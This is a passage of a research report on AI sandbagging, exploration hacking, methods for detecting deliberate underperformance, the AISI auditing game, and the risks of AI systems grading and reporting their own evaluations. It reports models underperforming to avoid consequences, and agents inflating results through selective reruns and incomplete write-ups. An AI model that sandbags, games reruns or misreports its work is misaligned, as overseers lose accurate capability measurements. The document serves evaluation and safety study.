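Sandbagging can also affect what a model learns. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely. Those attempts are its training data, so the model can influence the outcome of training by never trying the actions that work. This behavior is called exploration hacking (*Exploration Hacking*, 2026).

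The danger is easiest to see in a common form of training that compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and succeeds on each with probability p. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^8

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, 83% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success to reinforce. If the model avoids the successful approach so consistently that the chance falls to 0.1%, only 0.8% of groups do. When all eight attempts fail and receive the same reward, comparing them gives training nothing to reinforce, and the ability stays undeveloped.

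A model must underperform very consistently to resist training in this way. Even with a success rate of 0.1%, about eight of 1,000 groups would contain a success to reinforce, and each success would make the next more likely. A model that held back only occasionally would probably learn the skill.

*Exploration Hacking* describes model organisms, which are reasoning models fine-tuned to follow particular strategies for underperforming on biosecurity or AI research tasks. The researchers then tried to restore the suppressed ability with reinforcement learning, but the models avoided the high-reward actions, which prevented the training from reinforcing it. They also examined whether frontier models could reason about resisting training in this way and whether they were inclined to.

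The experiments show that a model can be trained to resist in this way, but not that it would develop the strategy during normal training. To do so, it would have to work out which behavior was being rewarded and start avoiding it before reinforcement made that behavior more frequent. If a model did this, it would be a serious problem for capability evaluations, because fine-tuning is one of the main ways to check whether a low score reflects weak elicitation. A developer whose fine-tuning failed to raise the score would naturally conclude that the model lacked the ability.

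### Whether "strategy" is the right word

Calling a low score strategic requires evidence both that the model can do better and that it fails in order to achieve something.

Psychologists face a similar problem with patients who may be faking memory loss. On a test with two options per question, someone who remembers nothing should get about half the answers right by guessing. A score far below half suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models instructed to underperform. The models favored certain answer positions, as a student might by repeatedly choosing option B, rather than avoiding the correct answers. They followed the instruction, but this way of lowering a score requires no knowledge of the answers, so their responses gave no sign that they had worked out which ones were right.

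This finding does not extend to every model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fall from 99% to 34% depended on the consequences described in the documents, and o3 stated its reason for failing. But a stated intention does not always predict performance either. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* describes coding tasks on which models wrote that they intended to sandbag but then produced correct code. A monitor that read only their reasoning would have reported sandbagging even though the score was accurate.

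*Lessons from a Chimp* compares research on scheming AI with the attempts to teach apes language in the 1970s, when researchers relied on striking anecdotes and attributed too much human thought to the apes. It argues that work on scheming is prone to the same mistake. The criticism is strongest when the prompt tells the model to give wrong answers, because the model is then just following instructions. It is weaker against experiments that change only the consequences of a high score and measure the effect over many questions.

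Role-play is another possible explanation. Stories about AI systems that deceive their makers are common in training text, and a test that places a warning about shutdown where the model will find it resembles the start of such a story. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found more scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3.1 than in Gemini 3.0 and 2.5. A reader asked whether the newer model was better at noticing opportunities to scheme, less aligned, or more willing to play along with fiction.

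The published score is too low under any of these explanations, but they predict different conditions under which the model will underperform again. A model that is playing a part should perform normally when the test looks mundane, even if a high score would have real consequences. A model that is protecting itself should underperform whenever it knows about those consequences, even when the test looks mundane. Experiments could distinguish between the two by varying how dramatic the scenario is while keeping the consequences the same.

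## Detecting and reversing deliberate underperformance

An evaluator who distrusts a low score can look for signs that the model is holding back, or try to raise the score and see how much it changes. Methods range from counting answers to retraining the model. Those that have worked best need far more access than sending the model prompts and reading its replies.

### Patterns in the answers

The simplest check, which needs only the model's answers, is whether it scores far below chance on a multiple-choice test. On 100 questions with four options each, random guessing gives 25 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3. A score of 10 is about 3.5 standard deviations below that average, and guessing would produce a score that low only about once in 7,000 tests. Unless the test is broken, as in the SecEval run that scored 0.3%, such a score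 is evidence that the model is deliberately avoiding correct answers. The same reasoning applies to patients who fake memory loss.

Checking for below-chance scores catches only extreme underperformance. GPT-6 Astra still scored 68.9% when OpenAI told it to sandbag, far above chance. The three small models told to underperform in *Below-Chance Blindness* did not fall below chance either. Each answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, and the lowest of the 12 scores was 15.6%, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

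Two of the models, Qwen and Phi, mostly ignored the instruction. Their scores fell as low as 2.4% and 3.0% when the prompt asked for the option least likely to be right, which shows that they could avoid correct answers. The third, a Llama model, had the strongest preference for certain answer positions, favoring options E and F.

To rule out the possibility that the questions had more tempting wrong answers at E and F, Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, rotated the options so that every answer moved to a new letter. Llama chose E on 51.2% of questions before the rotation and 49.9% after it. The sandbagging model got 72.1% right when the correct answer was at E, well above its honest average of 38%, but only 4.3% right when it was at A.

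An evaluator can measure this kind of preference with entropy, which shows how evenly the answers are spread. If p₁ to p₁₀ are the shares of answers at each of ten letters,

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₁₀ ln p₁₀) / ln 10

The entropy score is 1 if the model picks every letter equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. Llama's entropy fell from 0.972 when it answered honestly to 0.681 when it sandbagged.

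So far the signal has appeared clearly in only one small model, which was following an explicit instruction. That model repeated its letter after the rotation on only 37.3% of questions, short of the 50% that Cacioli had set in advance as the threshold for confirmation. The false alarm rate is unknown, since other high-pressure prompts might also make an honest model favor a few letters. A more capable model may choose its wrong answers by their content, which would leave no pattern of letters to find.

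*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* derives a statistical test from a mathematical model of an agent that weighs performance against its own survival. This test also needs only behavior, and it does not depend on letters. Cacioli describes it as empirically untested.

### Adding noise to the weights

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added small random numbers to a model's weights, the values it learned during training, and tested the model again. This noise should not much improve a model that is not sandbagging, but in one that is, it may disrupt the underperformance before it disrupts the underlying skill, so the score rises. The evaluator must be able to change the weights but does not need to see them.

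The researchers drew the random numbers from a normal distribution and raised its standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. They went through this range five times with different random numbers, then calculated an improvement ratio,

φ = m / b

where b is the score without noise and m is the highest score with it. For honest models, the average ratios on different tests ranged from 1.00 to 1.14. For sandbagging models they ranged from 1.18 to 10.3. Honest models can exceed 1 by luck, because m is the best of several hundred scores and therefore has the best-of-N bias.

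Most of these models were following an instruction to fail or had learned to hide their ability unless the prompt contained a password. Mistral Large's underperformance was closer to spontaneous. The researchers told it to do its best on math problems, but arranged for it to find a note saying that a high score would prevent its deployment. It solved about 20 of the 30 problems. With noise added, two versions of the model solved all 30, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note's incentives.

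A classifier that used only φ identified sandbagging with 96.2% accuracy in models it had not seen. The experiments paired each sandbagging model with an honest version. If only one model in 100 sandbagged, and the classifier labeled both kinds correctly 96% of the time, roughly 80% of the models it flagged would be honest.

Later results were weaker. Taylor and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.09 on tasks where their models sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. Models that were only instructed to sandbag typically had a ratio of about 2. The method also requires many test runs, which takes a lot of compute for long tasks. Tice and colleagues add that noise might damage the skills needed for harder tasks before it disrupts the sandbagging.

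### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe combines them into a single score,

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + c

where a₁ to aₙ are the activations, and the evaluator finds the values of w₁ to wₙ and c from labeled examples. Taylor and colleagues made such examples by telling each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character making a statement. They then ran the probe on the capability tests, where a high score means that the activations resemble those of the dishonest character.

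The method assumes that deliberate underperformance resembles lying inside the model. That is plausible when a model gives a wrong answer to a factual question, but less so when it plays a game badly, which requires no false statement. In tic-tac-toe, the probe gave one sandbagging model higher deception scores when it played correctly than when it blundered.

Evaluators also need to know what a normal score is. One honest model looked suspicious compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared when the researchers used a larger, more varied set.

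*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) examines how attention heads, the model components that pass information between different parts of a text, work together. Four models answered the same 400 questions under honest and sandbagging prompts. The researchers measured how closely the outputs of each pair of heads varied together, kept the strongest 25% of these links, and grouped the heads that normally work together.

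Sandbagging reduced the links within groups in all four models and with all four grouping methods. The smallest decrease was 0.31 percentage points, while rewording the honest prompt changed the figure by at most 0.24 points. Switching off the heads that had lost the most links recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off random heads, and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points.

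This result gives an evaluator both a warning sign and something to act on. But finding the right heads requires a comparison with a condition in which the model is known to be trying, which an evaluator may not have for an untrusted model.

### Training on correct answers

An evaluator can test for hidden ability by fine-tuning the model on correct answers to a few tasks and measuring its score on others. A few examples can hardly teach a model to program, so a large jump in its programming score suggests that it already knew how.

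In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They knew each model's true ability and tried to recover the hidden performance without using the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one good demonstration often recovered most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from. Training on one subject also tended to restore performance on others, even when each had its own password, but it did little if the model had not been underperforming on the subject used for training.

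Training on answers from a weaker model raised performance above that model's own level, but often left it far below what the password revealed. This weakens some evaluations by developers. Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which had tried to bring out Claude 3's dangerous capabilities by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

If evaluators have no good demonstrations but can recognize a correct answer, they can use reinforcement learning. This often worked for code, where the locked model sometimes succeeded by itself. It worked less well for math when the locked model was imitating a very weak model and so almost never produced a correct solution to reward.

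### The AI Security Institute's auditing game

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models were sandbagging, an advantage they would not have in a real audit. Taylor and colleagues removed this advantage in a game they ran with researchers from Anthropic and the nonprofit FAR.AI, and the UK AI Security Institute published the results in December 2025. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of similar size had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. A referee enforced the rules.

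Two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger, which let the red team confirm their true ability. The other three did not sandbag, and the red team had chosen them to test whether the blue team would raise false alarms. The evaluations covered reasoning, programming, science, computer security and tic-tac-toe. For comparison, the blue team had a small model that it knew was not sandbagging.

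In a practice round with simpler models, the blue team had caught one of two sandbaggers, become moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. In the first phase of the final game, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. To win, it had to give each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each honest model at most 50%, with clear evidence for each accusation.

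| Model | What it really was | Blue team's estimate after phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on the security test only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd phrasing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. If it had called every model honest, it would have been right about three. The rules may have encouraged it to exaggerate its confidence, but the ranking was also poor. After the first phase, the blue team wrote that only Cedar should be deployed.

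#### Methods that used only text

Taylor and colleagues tested ten methods in all, some of them only after the game. Three used nothing but the models' inputs and outputs.

The blue team read transcripts with help from automated tools and found nothing suspicious about Cedar, whose mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. The transcript reading also produced false alarms. One automated tool flagged Baobab's score on the science test as suspicious because it was almost exactly 50%. The blue team also distrusted Yew for repeating commands that had already failed. Yew was a copy of the small model the team was using as its honest reference, but its padding made it look larger, so the team expected more of it.

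Trying different prompts was just as misleading. The blue team tried encouragement, worked examples and Bible verses, expecting that only a sandbagger would improve much. Oak's score on the security test rose by eight percentage points, which helped the team catch it in the first phase. But some honest models improved more than Cedar, and different models responded to different prompts. Attempts to get the models to reveal that they were sandbagging, including asking them to predict what a user or developer would write, also failed to distinguish sandbaggers from honest models.

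#### Methods that used the models' internals

Four methods needed access to activations or weights. The deception probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests, a more consistent pattern than any other model showed. They were probably the best method of the first phase, but the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them. Baobab's odd phrasing set off false alarms that the team could not filter out. The probes also failed on Oak. When the blue team told Oak to sandbag, its performance fell but its deception scores did not rise, so the team disregarded those scores.

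After the game, the researchers tried probes trained specifically on sandbagging, which did about as well as the deception probes. They also tried noise injection, with the weak results described above, and sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into separate features that people can try to interpret. The autoencoders found features related to errors, hedging and refusal in the sandbagging models. But in the original Llama model, which was not sandbagging and had refused nothing, one of the most active features concerned refusing unethical requests, which an auditor could easily have mistaken for a sign of sandbagging. The researchers disagreed about whether the autoencoders would have helped the blue team.

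#### Methods that used training

The remaining three methods trained the models. The most successful was fine-tuning a model on one correct answer to a question from the test. Cedar's scores then rose sharply, which revealed that it was sandbagging. The method would probably have revealed Oak too, but the blue team ran out of time before trying it on the security test. When the researchers tried this later, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

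That figure also shows why the size of an improvement is hard to interpret. The hidden trigger raised Oak's score on the same test by only 13 points, so fine-tuning brought out far more than Oak had been hiding. Honest models also improved. Baobab gained ten points on the science test, which kept the blue team suspicious of it. Tic-tac-toe was useless for this purpose because the computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration.

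Training on one test and measuring performance on another worked for Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, but not for Oak. When the blue team tried it on Oak, they saw no improvement on the security test and mistakenly lowered their estimate to 49%. This matches the earlier finding that training on a subject where a model is not hiding anything does little to restore its performance on other subjects. The third method, training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, did not improve any scores, although it had worked in some earlier studies.

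Taylor and colleagues concluded that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Fine-tuning on a correct answer from the test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, so they recommend that developers consider it for tests of dangerous capabilities. It would also correct unintentional under-elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, argues that detection still matters because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. A developer that restored the score without investigating the cause would measure the model's capabilities more accurately but might miss signs of other deception.

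The game had only one blue team and ten models, including those in the practice round. It shows how the methods can fail, but not how often they would fail in real audits.

### Training with a weaker supervisor

Fine-tuning on correct answers requires someone who can produce them, and there may be no such person for open-ended research or tasks beyond human ability. A 2026 study by Ryd and colleagues, from the MATS research program, the nonprofit Redwood Research, the University of Oxford and Anthropic, examined whether a less capable model could supervise the training instead.

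According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally*, a red team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers on olympiad math, science and programming tasks up to 90% of the time when prompted to. A blue team had ten verified answers and two supervisors, GPT-4o-mini and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The red team knew how the blue team would train the model and could prepare for it, so the results should be conservative.

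| Training method | Share of full performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85–94% |
| Fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 8B's answers, math only | 40% |
| Fine-tuning on ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Almost no improvement in math |
| Fine-tuning on a supervisor's answers, then reinforcement learning | 88–99%, even with Llama 3.1 8B |

Reinforcement learning alone failed for two reasons. When a weak supervisor graded the answers, the model learned to write convincing but wrong ones. With only the ten verified answers to train on, it engaged in exploration hacking, meaning it avoided the good attempts that training would have reinforced. Fine-tuning the model beforehand made it attempt the tasks properly, so reinforcement learning could then build on its successes.

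These results look less favorable to reinforcement learning than those of Greenblatt and colleagues, but the conditions differed. The earlier experiments rewarded answers that were actually correct, and the locked models sometimes produced them. Here the grader could be fooled, and the red team had prepared the model for the training.

The combined method depends on the model being unable to tell training from real use. When the researchers gave the model information that distinguished the two, the share recovered with the weakest supervisor fell from 88% to 36% in math and from 99% to 60% in science. In some runs, reinforcement learning partly undid the benefit of the fine-tuning. The Decoder notes that developers would therefore have to make training and deployment look the same to the model, including the prompts and system settings. This will become harder if evaluation awareness keeps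 rising.

The tasks were also short and had clear answers. In a research project lasting days, a model has many more opportunities to do slightly worse than it could, and a weak supervisor would have more trouble noticing.

### Evidence from artificial sandbaggers

Nearly all these results come from models that researchers instructed or trained to underperform. Mistral Large was not instructed to, but it was responding to a note that the researchers had planted. Nobody has a collection of models known to sandbag without researchers inducing it, which would be needed to measure detection rates for such models.

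Models trained to sandbag for research may be easier to correct than real sandbaggers. A password-locked model follows a simple rule, which its developers usually add at the end of training. When Greenblatt and colleagues instead trained small models with the rule from the beginning, unlocking them took two to four times as much data. Some model organisms lose the behavior even after unrelated training.

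Real sandbaggers may be easier to catch in other respects. Cedar and Oak had learned directly when to fail and did not need to reason about it. A model that decided for itself to underperform would probably have to work out when and how, and that reasoning might be visible. The existing experiments therefore do not show whether detection rates would be higher or lower in practice.

*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test of whether a model is willing to sandbag that doesn't require first measuring its dangerous capabilities. The researchers give the model ordinary data-analysis questions, with a note presenting them as a test of whether it could falsify research results. They then train it on synthetic documents that make this claim more believable. If its score falls once it believes the claim, the model is willing to underperform to hide an ability. The drop would not prove that the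 model had sandbagged on any real test, but it would be evidence about the model's own tendencies rather than a behavior researchers had built in.

An outside evaluator's choice of method also depends on its contract with the developer. The AI Security Institute points out that the more promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often receive. A developer could run these methods for the evaluator, but the evaluator would then have to trust the developer's account of the results.

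| Method | Access required | Possible with text queries alone? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below-chance scores | Answers to multiple-choice questions | Yes | Misses all but extreme underperformance |
| Answer-position patterns | Answers to multiple-choice questions | Yes | Clear signal in only one small model |
| Transcript analysis | Full written outputs | Yes | Missed Cedar and raised false alarms |
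| Trying different prompts | Control over the prompts | Yes | Honest models also improve |
| Linear probes | Activations | No | False alarms and difficult calibration |
| Sparse autoencoders | Activations, and a separate tool trained for the model | No | Ambiguous features |
| Switching off attention heads | Activations, and permission to alter them | No | Needs a comparison with honest behavior |
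| Noise injection | Permission to alter the weights | No | Weak signal in the auditing game |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | Permission to train the model, and correct answers | No | Also improves honest models |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a weak supervisor | Permission to train the model, and a weaker model to supervise | No | Recovers much less if the model can recognize training |

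## When AI systems run and report the evaluations

The methods for catching sandbagging assume an evaluator who wants to find the true score. Developers now give parts of the evaluator's job to AI models, sometimes including the model under test.

### What AI systems already do

Anthropic reported in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that its staff, under time pressure, had used the model extensively to debug the software that ran the model's own evaluations, analyze the results and fix problems. It acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, could use such work to influence the measurement of its own capabilities. It also warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they do not fully understand. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, because it thought its training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous,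 coherent aims of this kind and it had found no evidence of them. That lack of evidence is less reassuring if the model also worked on the tests that looked for such aims.

Models also grade their successors. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, an online summary, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 as a grader in its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, including as part of a panel that marked proofs from a 2026 mathematics olympiad. *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, reports that AI systems increasingly also write the tests and check the code.

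*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that proposes experiments, runs them, analyzes the data, writes the paper and then reviews it. One of its papers passed the first round of peer review at a conference workshop that accepts 70% of submissions. In most AI research, people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to AISI's *Technical primer* of November 2026.

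### Why a related grader is a weak check

Suppose a model misreads a chemistry question and gets it wrong. A copy of the model that grades the answer will probably misread the question in the same way and mark the answer correct. If the developer asks another copy to check the grading, that copy is likely to agree. The published score would then be too high, even though neither the developer nor the model tried to deceive anyone.

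Even different models can make the same misreading if they learned from similar data. Shared aims are more dangerous, because a grader whose goal is to make the tested model look weak can choose which correct answers to mark wrong.

A second grader therefore adds little if it tends to be wrong on the same answers as the first. Suppose two graders each misjudge 8% of answers. The chance that both misjudge the same answer is

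e² + ρe(1 − e)

where e is the error rate of each grader and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With independent errors, ρ is 0.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders right | 84.6% | 88.8% |
| Graders disagree | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| Both graders wrong | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| Chance of error when they agree | 0.75% | 5.1% |

The correlated graders agree more often, which looks reassuring, but their agreement is about seven times as likely to be wrong.

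AI graders' errors can be substantially correlated in practice. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better answer in 400 pairs that already had a trusted verdict. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent graders would have.

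The researchers convert such correlations into an effective number of graders,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the actual number. By this measure the three leading models were worth about 1.4 independent graders, and a panel of ten based on smaller models was worth about 3.5.

Leading models from different companies made errors about as correlated as those of models from the same company. The average correlation was 0.42 across companies, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's models. The correlation between a leading model and a small one was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of graders, but the three leading models gave more accurate majority verdicts than the mixed panel.

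Hossain and colleagues could not identify the cause of the shared errors. Some may be mistakes in the trusted verdicts, which would make all accurate graders appear wrong on those pairs. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found shared errors when it compared language models with another kind of AI grader. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one grader of that kind.

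The bias can also lower a model's score. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used each model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that it shared. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. A developer that grades each new model with the previous one could therefore understate its progress, unless the grader has a reliable answer key.

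### Whether models favor their own work

A model that gives its own answers high marks may simply be good at the task. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticizes early research for overlooking this. A model whose answers are better than a rival's on every question should prefer its own every time. To separate bias from quality, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a model's marks for its own answers with independent reference marks for the same answers.

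Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used computer programs, where the truth is easy to establish. Twelve models wrote solutions to 177 coding problems. The same models then judged whether each solution would pass each of 5,685 tests. For every grader, the researchers calculated

rate of wrongly passing its own failures ÷ rate of wrongly passing unrelated models' failures

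A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, and the ratio for OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-120b was about 6. Two Claude models had ratios of 1.7 and 1.8, and four of the twelve models showed no clear preference. GPT-5 was also the most accurate grader, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it was far more likely to make mistakes when judging its own failures.

This can happen without favoritism, because a model that misinterprets a problem when writing a program may misinterpret it again when judging the program. The effect is the same for anyone relying on the published score.

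Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference shifted scores by up to ten points on HealthBench, where many criteria are matters of opinion. GPT-5 scored its own answers about four points higher than a panel of models did, though the panel is an imperfect reference. Two Llama models scored their own answers more strictly than those of other models. In a separate test of instruction following, a majority vote of five models from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

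### When the model writes the report

Epoch AI's October 2026 study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), shows what can happen when a model reports on its own experiments. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on GPUs (the chips used to train AI models) and no internet access. Each model had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with a method from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen.

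On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding improvements that did not count. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both write-ups made the work look better than it was. When the models could not make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, which is the same as publishing the best of several results. Their transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly, and only for some measures, and Sol's did not mention them. Both models also exaggerated how new their methods were.

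In a follow-up, GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the human paper's method without acknowledging the paper, which was probably in its training data. It scored higher than the other models, but a reader of its report would have thought it had invented that part of the method.

Epoch AI could not tell how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion or incoherent behavior. The study also covers only one research task. Still, the agents were in a similar position to a developer that publishes its own scores, because each one trained a model, tested it and chose what to report. These agents had a reason to report high scores, but an agent trying to keep a model under a capability threshold could use the same reruns to find the lowest score.

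A model's report can mislead even a reader who has other evidence. When peralice tested Fable 5.2 on tasks with tempting shortcuts, an automated grader marked some of the model's solutions as cheating. The model's explanations were so convincing that peralice first thought the grader was faulty. But the numbers in the explanations differed slightly from those in the code, and the differences changed what the solutions did.

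Apollo's tests for falsified data labels showed that how often models do such things varies widely. Case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog include agents that altered records, hid a code change and mislabeled a transcript. Anthropic collected these cases as examples for developers to measure and guard against, so they do not indicate how common the behavior is.

### Are AI evaluators more thorough and consistent than people?

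Defenders of automated evaluation can point out that people make mistakes too, and that a model can read every transcript while a person may skim a few. The Fable 5.2 episode supports this view, since the automated grader was right and the human reader was at first wrong. Automated review can also find flaws in the tests. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, discovered that agents had found the answer to a Cybench challenge in a configuration file where someone had accidentally left it. CAISI uses a transcript review tool to look for such cases.

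AI systems are not yet thorough in every part of an evaluator's job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of the evaluation group's regular work, such as planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. The best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

Errors can distort a score more when they are consistent, because they no longer cancel out. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. A team of people misjudges 50 answers at random, marking 30 correct ones wrong and 20 wrong ones correct, so the reported score is 59%. An AI grader also misjudges 50 answers, but all of them are wrong answers it marks correct, so it reports 65%. If it graded another 10,000 answers, the score would still be about five points too high.

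A grader's errors depend on which model it is grading, so they distort measurements of the pace of progress more than a constant error would, since a constant error would affect every model equally. A developer that switches from a grader unrelated to its models to a closely related one could see its scores rise without any improvement in the models.

### Three ways to divide the work

The risk depends on how much of the work people still do. When AI assists human evaluators, people choose the tests, decide how many times to run them and know which results they have left out. Anthropic's account of Opus 4.6 comes closest to this. The model had reached most of the benchmark levels that Anthropic used to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold for automated research, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought the model could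 fully replace an entry-level researcher. The company's CEO and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, made the final decision. A mistake in the model's analysis could have distorted the benchmark scores, but people also had the staff impressions and the survey to go on.

In a second arrangement, AI runs the evaluations and writes the report, and people sign it. The signature makes someone accountable, but it adds independent evidence only if the signer checks something other than the report. Epoch AI's researchers concluded that the models' write-ups were not directly untrue, so a signer who checked every sentence might have approved them. The signer would have had to read the transcripts or count the training runs to discover the reruns.

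AISI raises the possibility that AI could come to do all or nearly all the work of developing its successors. If AI systems also ran the developer, they would decide which model to test, how hard to try, how to grade the answers and what to publish. Sandbagging by a model and selective disclosure by its developer would then be hard to tell apart. One copy of a model might fail a test on purpose, another might mark correct answers wrong, and a third might publish the lowest of several scores. All three would produce the same misleadingly low score and might share the same aim.

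Outsiders would also lose an important source of information, the developer's human employees. METR could interview Anthropic's staff for its assessment, and employees can reveal what a company has withheld. In an organization run by AI, perhaps no human would know the true score. The AI system that wrote the report might not have it either, if the tested model had hidden its ability from the rest of the organization.

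An organization that uses AI to run and report its evaluations might be easier to examine in one respect. If it kept complete records, an outside evaluator could ask a saved copy of the AI evaluator the same question hundreds of times, under different conditions, and compare the answers, which nobody can do with a human employee. But the outside evaluator would need to know that the records were genuine, and the model might change its answers if it recognized the questioning as a test.

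### What could stay in separate hands

A developer can automate most of an evaluation and still leave some parts to people or systems that the tested model cannot influence.

Outside evaluators could write some of the test tasks and keep the answers to themselves. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), a test in which AI agents build other agents, stores the answers in a separate part of the system that the agents cannot reach and protects the final set of questions with a secret key. These measures prevent an agent from copying the answers, but a model could still fail the questions on purpose.

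Separate graders need not replace the AI grader completely. Where a program can run the code or compare a number, it should settle the matter. For other answers, Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the AI graders are and which mistakes they share. People could mark a random sample of the tested model's answers and use it to correct the full score:

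corrected score = (g − f) / (s − f)

Here g is the share of all answers that the AI grader passed, s is the share of correct answers it passes, and f is the share of wrong answers it passes. If the grader passed 80% of the answers, and s is 98% and f is 40% in the sample, the corrected score is 69%. The sample has to come from the model under test. If the developer instead used an f of 10%, measured on an unrelated model's answers, it would get a corrected score of 80% and miss the problem.

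Open-ended research needs human graders who know the subject well. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' own authors graded the output and rejected both results, even though the agents had done all the engineering without help. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that an AI reviewer could not be trusted by itself. A review that also considered the research artifacts behind each paper exposed three kinds of failure.

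An outside evaluator could also repeat a random sample of the tests. If AI falsified 5% of the results in a large evaluation, a sample of 100 would include at least one false result with a probability of

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

If an evaluator checks a developer's results by repeating some of the tests, the developer has to commit to its results before it learns which tests will be repeated. One different outcome would not prove that a result was falsified, because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The evaluator would need to repeat the suspicious tests several times. Even then, repetition may not reveal sandbagging, because the model might sandbag again and produce the same false score.

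Logs of computing use would help reveal omitted results. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* sends every request to a model through a separate program that limits usage and records it, so an agent cannot secretly use a stronger model. A similar log, kept where the AI evaluator could not edit it, would have shown the extra training runs that Sol's write-up left out.

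## What outside evaluators need to see, and what they are shown

A complete log of tests helps outsiders only if the developer lets one of them read it. Developers decide how much access outside evaluators get, from using the same chat interface as customers to working inside the company. Each additional kind of access lets evaluators find failures they could not have found before, but still leaves others hidden.

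### Text queries to a released model

An evaluator who can send prompts to a released model and read the replies can repeat any public benchmark. That is enough to detect a gap between the advertised score and the released model's score, as Epoch AI did with OpenAI's o3. The evaluator needs no special contract, so the developer cannot edit the results.

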